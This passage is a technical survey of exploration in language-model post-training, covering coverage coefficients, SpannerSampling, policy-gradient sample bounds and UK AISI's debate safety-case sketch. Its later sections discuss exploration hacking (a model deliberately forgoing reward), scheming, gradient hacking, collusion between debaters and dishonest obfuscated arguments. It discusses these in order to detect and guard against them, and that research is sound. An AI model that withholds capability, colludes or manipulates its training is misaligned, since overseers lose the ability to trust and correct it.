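Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) is perhaps the simplest algorithm for this setting. In each round it fits $\theta$ to the reward differences observed so far, draws two responses to a new prompt from the resulting policy, requests their rewards and adds them to its data. Nothing directs it towards untested responses. In the worst case it needs

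$$T_{\mathrm{data}} \;\gtrsim\; \min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\, \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$$

reward requests, even with a handful of features and a modest target for accuracy. Foster and colleagues take this bound from the 2024 work that introduced XPO, an algorithm designed to avoid it.

XPO adds one term to the DPO loss, $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_{\theta}(y_2^i \mid x^i)$, where the $y_2^i$ are responses that the base model gave in earlier rounds. Since training minimises the loss, this term moves probability away from what the base model usually produces and towards alternatives that the data have not yet ruled out. This is a form of optimism, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. XPO needs about $d^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ reward requests. This bound does not include the coverage coefficient, so it is the same whether the base model gives the best response once in a hundred attempts or once in a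 trillion.

The extra term makes the loss non-convex. A developer can run gradient descent on it, but no known algorithm provably finds the minimum in polynomial time, even for linear softmax policies with few possible responses. The bound on reward requests holds only if the learner finds the minimum.

Foster and colleagues then prove that no algorithm in their framework can avoid the coverage coefficient altogether, because it reappears in the number of samples:

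$$T_{\mathrm{comp}} \;\gtrsim\; \min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\, \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}.$$

The proof uses a single prompt. One hidden response earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The base model almost always gives the same worthless response and gives the hidden one with a tiny probability $p$. A learner could request rewards for responses it has never sampled, but it would need to request them for at least an eighth of all possible responses. It could also guess $\theta$, since a policy with nearly the right $\theta$ would often produce the hidden response, but this takes exponentially many guesses in a space with many dimensions. Otherwise, it has to draw about $1/p$ responses from the base model.

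The bound applies even to a learner that can sample from every policy in the class. It holds only when there are many features, at least 1,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. The exact theorem also halves the exponent, so the proven minimum at $\beta = 0.1$ is only on the order of 150 samples. At $\beta = 0.02$, with enough features and poor enough coverage, the minimum is about 70 billion samples.

On this account, deliberate exploration can reduce the number of ratings needed but not the number of samples. The saving can still be large, because a human rating or a run of a slow proof checker often costs much more than another sample.

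### How SpannerSampling works

Foster and colleagues show that one algorithm, SpannerSampling, can use few ratings while the number of samples grows with coverage no faster than necessary. It first looks for pairs of responses worth rating, then uses the ratings to explore further.

In the first phase it takes a new prompt and draws many pairs of responses from the base model. For each pair it computes the difference in features, $v = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$, because the difference in reward is a linear function of $v$. It then checks whether the pairs it has already kept say much about this direction. It does so with the matrix $\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum v v^{\top}$, where the sum runs over the kept pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The quantity

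$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

is small if earlier pairs differed in similar ways and large if they did not. If it exceeds a threshold $\nu$, the algorithm requests rewards for both responses, keeps the pair and goes on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair without asking for a rating.

If responses differed only in length and politeness, it would be enough to rate a few pairs that differed in length and a few that differed in politeness. After that, another pair that differed only in length would not be worth rating. With $d$ features there are $d$ independent directions, so the number of pairs that pass the test is at most a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\nu$, however many pairs the algorithm draws. The algorithm can therefore search the base model's output for rare kinds of response without needing more ratings.

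In the second phase, the algorithm fits $\theta$ to all the observed reward differences by least squares. For each new prompt, it draws a comparison response $y'$ from the base model. It then draws $y$ from the base model reweighted by $\exp(\hat{r}/\beta)$, where $\hat{r}$ is the estimated advantage of $y$ over $y'$, or zero if the pair fails the uncertainty test. It requests rewards for both responses, adds them to the data and fits $\theta$ again. At the end, it returns a randomly chosen policy from this phase.

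The algorithm reweights the base model by rejection sampling, drawing responses from it and accepting each with a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat{r}/\beta)$. Setting uncertain advantages to zero keeps the number of draws manageable. Without that step, a mistaken estimate could give a huge weight to responses that the base model almost never produces, and the algorithm would need many more draws to obtain them. Optimism would instead treat the uncertain responses as promising.

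The number of reward requests is at most about

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{d^2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, and it does not depend on coverage. The number of samples is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities.

Like the general bounds for locks, the formula describes how the number of reward requests grows and can be uninformative for a given problem. With 4,000 features, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$, it allows 1.6 billion requests. The coverage coefficient at that $\beta$ is at most about 22,000, so passive training may well need fewer. At $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.02$, the formula gives 40 billion, but the coefficient can be as high as $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the advantage of choosing what to rate becomes enormous.

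SpannerSampling also has a practical drawback that the training bounds don't cover. Ordinary training produces new weights that can answer a prompt with a single draw. SpannerSampling instead returns a procedure for filtering the base model's responses, so every answer after training takes on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws. The constants are also large. With a coefficient of 21,550 and 1,000 rounds in the second phase, the settings in the proof require about 42 million draws to estimate one normalising constant before the algorithm picks a response. Plain sampling would find the one-in-a-million response in about a million draws, though it would need a rating for each one. The settings in the proof also depend on the coverage coefficient, which a developer would not know.

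### Why a better training objective is not enough

Developers would much rather change the loss than filter millions of samples. Foster and colleagues prove that changing the loss can't give the same guarantee for linear softmax policies. They call an algorithm "proper" if it requests rewards only for responses it has sampled from policies in the class. Any algorithm that picks its exploration policy by minimising a loss over the class is proper, whatever the loss, including online DPO and XPO.

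Their theorem relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. If it is true, no proper algorithm can both use only polynomially many reward requests and run in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $\exp(1/\beta)$. SpannerSampling does both. XPO needs few reward requests, so under the same hypothesis no one can implement it efficiently for linear softmax policies in general.

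The proof expresses exploration as a logic problem. Each response stands for a clause in a formula, and $\theta$ stands for an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. Any policy in the class almost always gives a worthless response unless its $\theta$ satisfies a large share of the clauses. To explore with a policy from this class, the learner would first have to find such an assignment, which is hard. SpannerSampling does not need to find one, because it can draw useful responses directly from the base model and pick them out one at a time.

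This is a worst-case result, so an exploration bonus may still help on problems developers care about. The theorem restricts only how the learner explores, but the final policy can take any form. Foster and colleagues leave open whether another way of representing policies would make exploration during training efficient.

### Exploring one piece at a time

The coverage coefficient compares whole responses, so small differences at each token multiply. If a base model opens the 20-step lock by choosing at random, the right choice at each step is at most twice as likely under the ideal policy. For the whole sequence, however, the ratio can be as high as $2^{20}$. Foster and colleagues therefore define a token-level coefficient,

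$$C_{\mathrm{cond}} = \max_{h,\,x,\,a_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})},$$

where $a_h$ is the token at position $h$ and $a_{1:h-1}$ are the tokens before it. In the lock it is at most 2.

They give a second algorithm that uses a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cond}}$ instead of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. It works backwards from the last token. At each position it collects informative partial responses, returns to them to try different continuations, and estimates how much reward each next token would lead to. Each step can be a single token or a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

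This works even though the learner gets a score only for complete responses, because of an additional assumption that the ideal policy is itself a linear softmax policy at every token. In effect, the prospects of a partial response must be a linear function of its features, apart from a shift that is the same for every next token. In the lock, the features of a half-finished sequence would have to reflect whether the first ten choices were right, so a learner with such features has already overcome much of the difficulty. The assumption doesn't follow from the reward for whole responses being linear. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, with a much worse dependence on the other quantities than SpannerSampling has.

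### The coverage profile

Because the coverage coefficient is a maximum, a single rare response to a single prompt can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that shows how common such failures are. For a model $\hat{\pi}$ and a target distribution $\pi$, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

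where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is 0.03, then 3% of the responses drawn from the target are at least 1,000 times rarer under the model. A lower value is better.

How well best-of-N works depends on the profile because the ratio determines how many draws it takes to find a response. Suppose the target policy always answers a certain prompt correctly, and the model gives each of those answers at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the target policy does. The model then answers correctly with probability at least 1/1,000, so 3,000 draws contain a correct answer at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't extend to the responses that count towards $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$. Chen and colleagues prove that with a number of draws proportional to $N$, the gap in reward between best-of-N and the target policy is on the order of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, and that a good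 profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

Pretraining targets the distribution that produced the training text, so coverage of a task has to come from that distribution. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ is 0.5%, the loss from best-of-N is at most about 5%. If the data contain no correct responses, there is little reason to expect that predicting the data well would produce any.

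#### Coverage and cross-entropy

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ over real text. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model, this equals the average of $\log(\pi/\hat{\pi})$, the KL divergence from the data distribution. The coverage profile instead measures how often $\log(\pi/\hat{\pi})$ is at least $\log N$. A tiny share of responses can dominate the average if their probability under $\hat{\pi}$ is extremely low.

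Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 1% of the time, and a model learns from 50 tosses. There is about a 60% chance that none of them is heads, in which case the model that fits the data best gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is then infinite, because heads can still occur. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 1% for any $N$, because the model fails to cover only the 1% of tosses that land heads.

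Long texts cause the same problem in a milder form. KL divergence bounds the coverage profile directly, with $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, but the divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. At a divergence of 10, the bound guarantees a coverage failure of at most 10% only with more than $10^{43}$ samples per prompt. In tests on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile was about the same at every length.

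The main theorem of Chen and colleagues explains how next-token prediction can give good coverage anyway. If a model makes an observed response $N$ times less likely than the true distribution does, it loses $\log N$ in log-likelihood on that example. A model that does this on many examples fits the data worse than the true distribution, so maximum likelihood won't select it. The argument needs only a lower limit on the loss from each failure, so it doesn't matter if some failures are far worse. The resulting bound therefore depends little or not at all on response length. The argument also assumes that the model class contains the true distribution.

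The theorem concerns the model that maximises the likelihood, which real optimisers may not reach. For models with frozen features, Chen and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can have much worse coverage on long responses, and that normalising the size of each update removes this dependence on length. In one of their graph-reasoning runs, coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept improving, and for large $N$ coverage better predicted whether $N$ attempts would include a success. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy may therefore pick a poor one for best-of-N, and perhaps for reinforcement learning too.

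#### Why nobody can simply measure it

The coverage profile is hard to estimate from a corpus because its definition contains $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the data distribution gives to a complete response. A corpus provides examples from that distribution but not their probabilities, and most long passages occur only once, so their frequencies are poor estimates. Cross-entropy can be estimated from the same examples because it uses only the model's own probabilities. The coverage profile is easier to estimate in distillation, where a model learns from a larger "teacher" model whose probabilities are available.

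Chen and colleagues propose a tournament as a substitute. For every pair of checkpoints, it counts how often one gives a held-out response at least $N$ times the probability that the other does. The winner is the checkpoint that its strongest opponent beats least often. On the graph task, the tournament found better checkpoints for repeated sampling than the KL divergence did. But it only compares the candidates with one another, so if all of them give almost no probability to the same good responses, the counts won't reflect it.

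This is a serious problem for basing an exploration guarantee on coverage. In the earlier example of a model that bluffs about a proof it cannot verify, the developer would need to know that the base model gives an honest admission often enough for training to find it. If all the checkpoints almost always bluff, the developer could not use cross-entropy or a tournament to detect that the admission is missing.

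### The base model barrier

The results on how many samples are needed do not cover the policy-gradient methods that developers use. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simple version of these methods and finds that the number of samples required depends sharply on how likely the base model is to give the right answer.

In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response of $L$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of $k$. The features are frozen, and training adjusts a vector of weights. They assume a margin $\gamma$: some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any other whenever all the previous tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the exact response and 0 for anything else. The policy-gradient update has no baseline, so only a correct response changes the weights. The trial responses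 can come from the base model or from a mixture that includes it.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the base model gives the correct response. For prompts on which it is at least $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method can raise the average success rate to $1 - \varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward requests, up to logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 110,000 for $\alpha = 1/1{,}000$ and about $10^{14}$ for $\alpha = 10^{-12}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count a prompt as on the base model's "support" if $\alpha$ shrinks no faster than a polynomial as responses get longer. Off the support, the base model does little better than random guessing, which succeeds with probability $k^{-L}$, and the cost can be exponential in the length.

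The likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ extends the analysis from single prompts to overall error. It is the highest value that the base model's probability of success exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Reaching an overall error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/Q(\varepsilon) + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward requests. Suppose the base model succeeds at least 1% of the time on 95% of prompts and has almost no chance on the other 5%. Reaching an error of 6% then takes fairly few requests, since $1/Q(0.06)$ is at most 100. Reaching 4% requires progress on the prompts where the model has almost no chance, and the number of requests may jump to the order of $k^L$.

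Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any learner with access to the base model and rewards for complete responses needs about as many requests as their algorithm does. Changing the pretraining method doesn't remove this barrier. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, any method can produce a model that does no better than guessing on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training with a suitable step size reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$. In this setting, then, reinforcement learning needs many requests to bring the worst-case error far below what supervised training achieved.

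The barrier largely disappears if a verifier reports after every token whether the response is correct so far. The learner can then try tokens at the first position until the verifier accepts one, keep that token, and move to the next position. In the worst case this takes about $(Lk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward requests. With $L = 100$ tokens and a vocabulary of $k = 50{,}000$, $Lk$ is 5 million, while $k^L$ is about $10^{470}$. A base model that often gets the next token right reduces the number of requests further, even if it almost never gets a whole response right.

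Foster and colleagues' token-by-token algorithm needs no such verifier, but its features have to reflect how well a partial response is likely to turn out. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu instead get this information from an outside verifier, which they assume is always right. They leave open how to learn an accurate verifier efficiently. Checking whether half a proof is on the right track can be much harder than checking a finished proof.

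They also tested the theory on a synthetic task with 128-token responses, a vocabulary of 32 and prompts in 32 clusters. At the centres of four clusters, the base model's probability of success was below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 responses each, rewards for complete responses made no visible difference to these four, while rewards for each step raised their average success. Four million responses would hardly ever include a one-in-a-trillion success, so rewards for complete responses were likely to help these four only if learning on the other clusters carried over. It did not, but the clusters' centres were at right angles to each other, which limits how much training on one can improve results on another. Real prompts may have more in common. A comparison of the language model Qwen3-8B with its base model doesn't settle this, because it used 64 answers per problem,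 which will usually include no success even if the true rate is one in a thousand.

### How far the theorems apply to real training

In practice, reinforcement learning usually changes the features as well as the final weights. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning can behave as if the features were fixed, but they call the extension to general policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. SpannerSampling depends heavily on fixed features, because it selects what to rate by comparing features that stay the same throughout training and are rich enough to express the ideal policy. It is unclear what would replace that comparison for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

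The lower bounds depend less on linearity, since a problem that is hard for a simple class of policies doesn't become easy just because the class gets bigger. But they do depend on what the learner can observe, which in Foster and colleagues' framework is sampled responses and their features. A developer can also see the probability that a model gives to any response, and Foster and colleagues note that lower bounds may be harder to prove for a learner with that information.

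Assuming a single correct response often overstates the barrier. Suppose a theorem has a million acceptable proofs and the base model gives each one a probability of one in a billion. Its chance of producing an acceptable proof is one in a thousand. The coverage coefficient is at most about 1,000, because the ideal policy can spread its probability over all the proofs.

All of these results also depend on the reward being correct, at least on average. If it is not, good coverage only means that training will quickly find whatever scores well.

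Perhaps the most important qualification is that the lower bounds describe the hardest problems, where every response but one scores zero. Suppose instead that the 20-step lock gave a score equal to the fraction of correct choices. With a base model that chooses at random and $\beta = 0.01$, the coverage coefficient is about 917,000. Yet a learner could almost certainly identify all 20 correct choices from 400 random attempts by comparing the average scores for the two options at each step. A large coefficient therefore doesn't show that a particular problem requires many attempts, because partial credit can lead a learner to responses that the base model would almost never produce.

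A developer can also change the base model before reinforcement learning begins. If the model's outputs almost never include admissions that it can't verify a proof, the developer could write some and train the model on them. This takes much less computation than any of the search algorithms, but it works only if the developer already knows which behaviour is missing.

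## The view that alignment training needs an exploration guarantee

Developers will find it harder to know which behaviour is missing once AI systems do research that people struggle to check. Buhl and colleagues, on the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sketch a way to train such systems. They argue that relying on this method would be unsafe without an exploration guarantee.

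Their sketch is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Much of the evidence does not exist yet, and the sketch is meant partly to identify what is missing.

### Training by debate

In debate training, two AI systems argue about a question, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, decides who won, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so honest answers should win more often than dishonest ones. The debaters repeatedly choose one disputed step and argue about it, until the judge only has to rule on a single small claim instead of following every argument. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which follows one path through the possible moves but still gives evidence about who is the better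 player.

They imagine using the trained model as a research agent in an offline data centre. It works on a question for about 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. Their case that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
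2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues there.
4. The setting is one where the remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about error rates in equilibrium depends on the rules of the debate and on the judges. By May 2025, experiments had found that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. Buhl and colleagues report that this improvement had not carried over to settings where the debaters have little or no extra information.

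UK AISI calls this kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Pfau (2025), who co-wrote the sketch, describes it in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* as a middle ground between testing and full verification. Tests can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular network will always behave safely seems very hard. A proof about equilibria is more feasible because it concerns the rules of the game instead of the network's weights, but it applies to a trained model only if training has reached an equilibrium.

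### From convergence to a global equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three parts: there is an equilibrium that realistic models could play, training has converged, and the point it converged to is globally close to an equilibrium.

Realistic models may not be able to play an honest equilibrium. Debaters with unlimited computation could settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. But when computation is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. UK AISI notes that a debater can build such an argument in polynomial time, while an honest opponent may need exponential time to refute it. If obfuscated arguments win, dishonesty is the best policy available, and more exploration would only make the debaters better at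 it.

Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on prover–estimator debate, a protocol designed to make obfuscated arguments lose. The prover, Alice, breaks her conclusion into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. The safety case would require a proof that there is an equilibrium in which Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.

The protocol also requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent subclaims, all of which must be true. If each subclaim has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 97%, the conclusion's probability drops to about 74%. Training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so Bob's estimates will be slightly wrong, and errors of this size could change the answer.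 The protocol doesn't answer unstable questions, which keeps it safe but makes it less useful if many important questions are unstable.

Convergence is easier to support. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and check that the outputs seem roughly reasonable. This would suggest a local equilibrium, where small changes to either debater's weights no longer help.

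The step from a local to a global equilibrium is the weakest part of the argument. It requires that training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic amount of time, that exploration hacking is the main way it could fail to find one, and that exploration hacking has not occurred. The argument relies on an exploration guarantee as evidence for the last point, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of one a "major gap".

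They also say their focus on exploration hacking is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence box in their diagram empty. One alternative is that gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum, and they have no good evidence against this. Another is gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training to manipulate it. They assume a system that isn't extremely superhuman couldn't do this.

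An exploration guarantee would also rule out a bad local minimum, because it covers missing reward whatever the cause. The hunch therefore matters less than it would for a test that looked only for deliberate avoidance, which would depend on the hunch being right.

### Asking about reward instead of scheming

People usually worry that a capable model in training might be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. Researchers would have to define scheming before they could prove that a model isn't doing it, and Buhl and colleagues think the concept is hard to formalise. They prefer to ask whether the model is forgoing substantial reward under a clear objective. If it isn't, and the reward is mostly trustworthy, the model is probably optimising for what the developers wanted.

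For example, one debater might know a good counterargument and never use it, perhaps to keep people from learning about it. Another might never use it because it never came up in training. Both lose debates they could have won, and the developer can in principle look for those losses without knowing the debaters' motives.

In the online discussion of the sketch, UK AISI applies this reasoning to collusion between the debaters. If Bob deliberately overlooks a flaw in Alice's argument, he could have earned more reward in that debate by pointing it out. So evidence that neither debater has a much better strategy left to try is also some evidence against collusion. The sketch covers collusion between a judge model and the debaters in less detail. The team hopes the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, and perhaps incapable of exploration hacking.

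Because the test doesn't measure motives, a scheming model could pass it by earning full reward throughout training and then behave differently once deployed. The exploration guarantee can't rule this out, so the safety case also relies on continued training during deployment.

### Why both debaters have to try alternatives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward for a response doesn't depend on what another learner is doing. In a debate it does, and this makes exploration harder. Suppose Alice can use honest arguments or impressive but flawed ones. Bob can object in general terms every time, or he can check each argument and point out any flaw, objecting in general terms only if he finds none. Alice's chances of winning might be:

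| | Bob only objects in general terms | Bob checks for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's argument is flawed** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Alice's argument is honest** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Bob has never tried checking Alice's arguments, Alice does best with flawed ones, and nothing Bob has tried works better against them than his current strategy. Training can settle on these two strategies even though checking would raise Bob's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.9.

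The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. If $J(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is Alice's chance of winning and Bob's is $1 - J$, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi_B) - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi_A, \pi').$$

This is the amount Alice could gain by switching to her best policy while Bob's stays fixed, plus the amount Bob could gain by switching to his while Alice's stays fixed. In the bad outcome, the gap is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, all of which Bob could gain by switching. If Alice is honest and Bob checks, the gap is $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$, so neither has a reason to switch.

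Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey a related family of games, in which two policies compete to give the response that people prefer. They call a policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash policy and regard a small gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment.

This certificate is hard to verify because the maximum and minimum range over all policies, including those no one has tried. A developer could estimate the gap by freezing Alice and training Bob further to see whether he starts winning more, which is one of the checks Buhl and colleagues suggest, but this gives only a lower bound. If Bob still never tries checking, the measured gap is 0 even though the true gap is 0.7.

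While Alice's policy is frozen, Bob faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. To certify that the gap is small, the developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee for each debater against the other's current policy. Poor coverage and infeasible computation are obstacles to both guarantees.

Good play can also remove the evidence that sustains it. Once Alice is always honest, Bob wins 30% of debates whether or not he checks, so the reward gives him no reason to keep checking. But if he checks with probability $q$, a flawed argument wins with probability $0.8 - 0.7q$, which is less than the 0.7 Alice gets from honesty only when $q$ is more than $1/7$. If Bob checks less often than that, Alice does better with flawed arguments again. To keep an honest equilibrium, Bob needs experience of flawed arguments that Alice would no longer use, and Alice needs to have seen them lose.

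### What has been proved about learning in games

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that this loss of information slows learning even in very small games. In their setting, two players repeatedly choose from a few actions each, and one player's loss is the other's gain. The players have "bandit feedback", so they learn only the results of the actions they took, and they don't see each other's actions.

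One player chooses a row of the following table and wants a low number, while the other chooses a column and wants a high one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} - \varepsilon & \tfrac{1}{3} + \varepsilon \\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{2}{3} \end{pmatrix}$$

The row player's best policy depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is positive or negative, which it doesn't know. The column player's best policy is to choose each column half the time, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Both rows then have an average loss of exactly ½, so the row player learns nothing about $\varepsilon$, however long it plays.

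If the column player instead picks the first column with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, the first row's expected cost is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\delta}{3} - 2\delta\varepsilon$. Flipping the sign of $\varepsilon$ now changes this cost by $4\delta\varepsilon$, so detecting the sign takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. With a large, constant $\delta$, the row player can detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ rounds. But if the column player has to approach its own best policy, $\delta$ must shrink. When $\delta$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, the smallest detectable $\varepsilon$ is also about $T^{-1/4}$.

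Fiegel and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound for last-iterate convergence, which requires the policies the players use in each round to approach an equilibrium. In the worst case, the root-mean-square duality gap can't shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$. If only the average of the policies so far has to approach an equilibrium, the rate can be $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds at the faster rate and 100 million at the slower one.

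They also give algorithms that match the slower rate, up to logarithmic factors. The simplest explores in some rounds, about 200 of the first 10,000, and uses the best policies found so far in the rest. The players have to explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number at the start. A more practical algorithm pulls both policies toward random play, with a strength chosen for the planned number of rounds. With the constants in its proof, it needs about 250 billion rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.01 in a game with two actions per player.

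The slower rate isn't necessarily a barrier for debate training. A developer needs good policies only at the end of training and can let the debaters explore until then. The faster rate, however, applies to average policies, and Fiegel and colleagues note that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. A developer could store many versions of a debater and choose one at random for each debate, but some of them would be weak early versions. Last-iterate convergence matters more when a model keeps learning during deployment, because people are already using its answers.

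Debaters also read each other's arguments, unlike the players in the lower bound. Fiegel and colleagues point out that players who see each other's actions can estimate every entry in the table and recover the faster rate. This works for a small table, but if Alice and Bob each write just 100 tokens, the table has about $10^{940}$ entries, one for each pair of arguments.

The size of the table also weakens the result that Buhl and colleagues cite as evidence that training could find an equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. If the game is tabular, meaning that a table can list all the payoffs, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium in time linear in the size of the table. Computing an equilibrium from known payoffs is easier than learning one by playing. Buhl and colleagues call the result weak evidence and acknowledge that debate is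 not tabular. They add that debate may be a slow case, because a model that knows something by intuition might need an enormous tree of arguments to prove it.

Cai and colleagues survey preference games, where the results are closer to language models and several methods have proofs of last-iterate convergence. But these games compare single responses instead of long exchanges of arguments. The proof that the equilibrium is unique also covers only policies that give nonzero probability to the same responses as the base model. Such policies can still give a response a probability of one in a trillion, so low that training would almost certainly never sample it.

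### When a stuck debater looks finished

Convergence proofs for gradient descent usually require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that any local minimum is also a global one. Pfau notes that the models now in use generally don't have this property. UK AISI writes in its research agenda that learning theory can show convergence to a near-optimum "only if everything is convex". This is fair for the gradient methods that developers use on large networks, but too strong for learning theory as a whole. R-MAX and OLIVE have guarantees without convexity, though they rely on tables of states or searches through all the candidates.

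A debater doesn't even need to be in a local minimum to appear finished. Suppose a single weight $w$ controls how often Bob checks for flaws, with $q = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. Against Alice's flawed arguments, his average reward is $0.2 + 0.7q$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dw}\big(0.2 + 0.7q\big) = 0.7\,q(1-q).$$

If Bob checks once in a million debates, the slope of his reward curve is about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. Increasing $w$ would always raise his reward, so there is no local optimum, but the curve is practically flat. Bob gets less than a quarter of the reward he could. The outputs may also seem reasonable, because Alice has learned to make convincing arguments. Both signs that Buhl and colleagues would use as evidence of convergence could therefore be present.

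The opposite problem is that training may never level off. In the discussion of the sketch, one critic predicts that further reinforcement learning will always improve the debaters' ratings, as it might for chess players. Developers would then have to decide how good the debaters must be to bring out what the model already knows. Many methods for learning in games also fail to converge. Fiegel and colleagues note that with standard regret-minimising methods, the policies in individual rounds generally don't approach an equilibrium, even though their average does.

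UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, asks whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum. It also asks whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on the second question.

### Whether the problem is easier than alignment

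The same critic argues that a complete solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a long password that the developers could verify but never guess, and would be rewarded for revealing it. If the developers can guarantee that the model isn't forgoing any such reward, they can get it to reveal anything it knows that they can check. The critic doubts that this is much easier than getting the model to want to help. The critic adds that the tree of possible arguments may be too large to explore well enough, even with a cooperative model.

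The problem in the password example is clearly defined but still hard. It is a combination lock to which the model already has the answer, so sampling can't show whether the model is hiding it. The evidence would probably have to come from inside the network, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for examining a model's internals will be necessary. A weaker guarantee could compare the model only with strategies that a training run of a given size would find. That might be achievable, but it would allow the model to hold back anything harder to find.

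Buhl and colleagues remain optimistic because they think research is more likely to succeed on a well-defined problem. In a discussion of the agenda, a member of the team said that working on the sketch had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the alignment problem, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. The critic also thinks that handling some cases at some levels of capability is very doable. With a clear objective, researchers can at least train models to avoid a known rewarded behaviour and then see which methods detect the avoidance. It is less clear that these methods would work on a model that hides something no one knows about.

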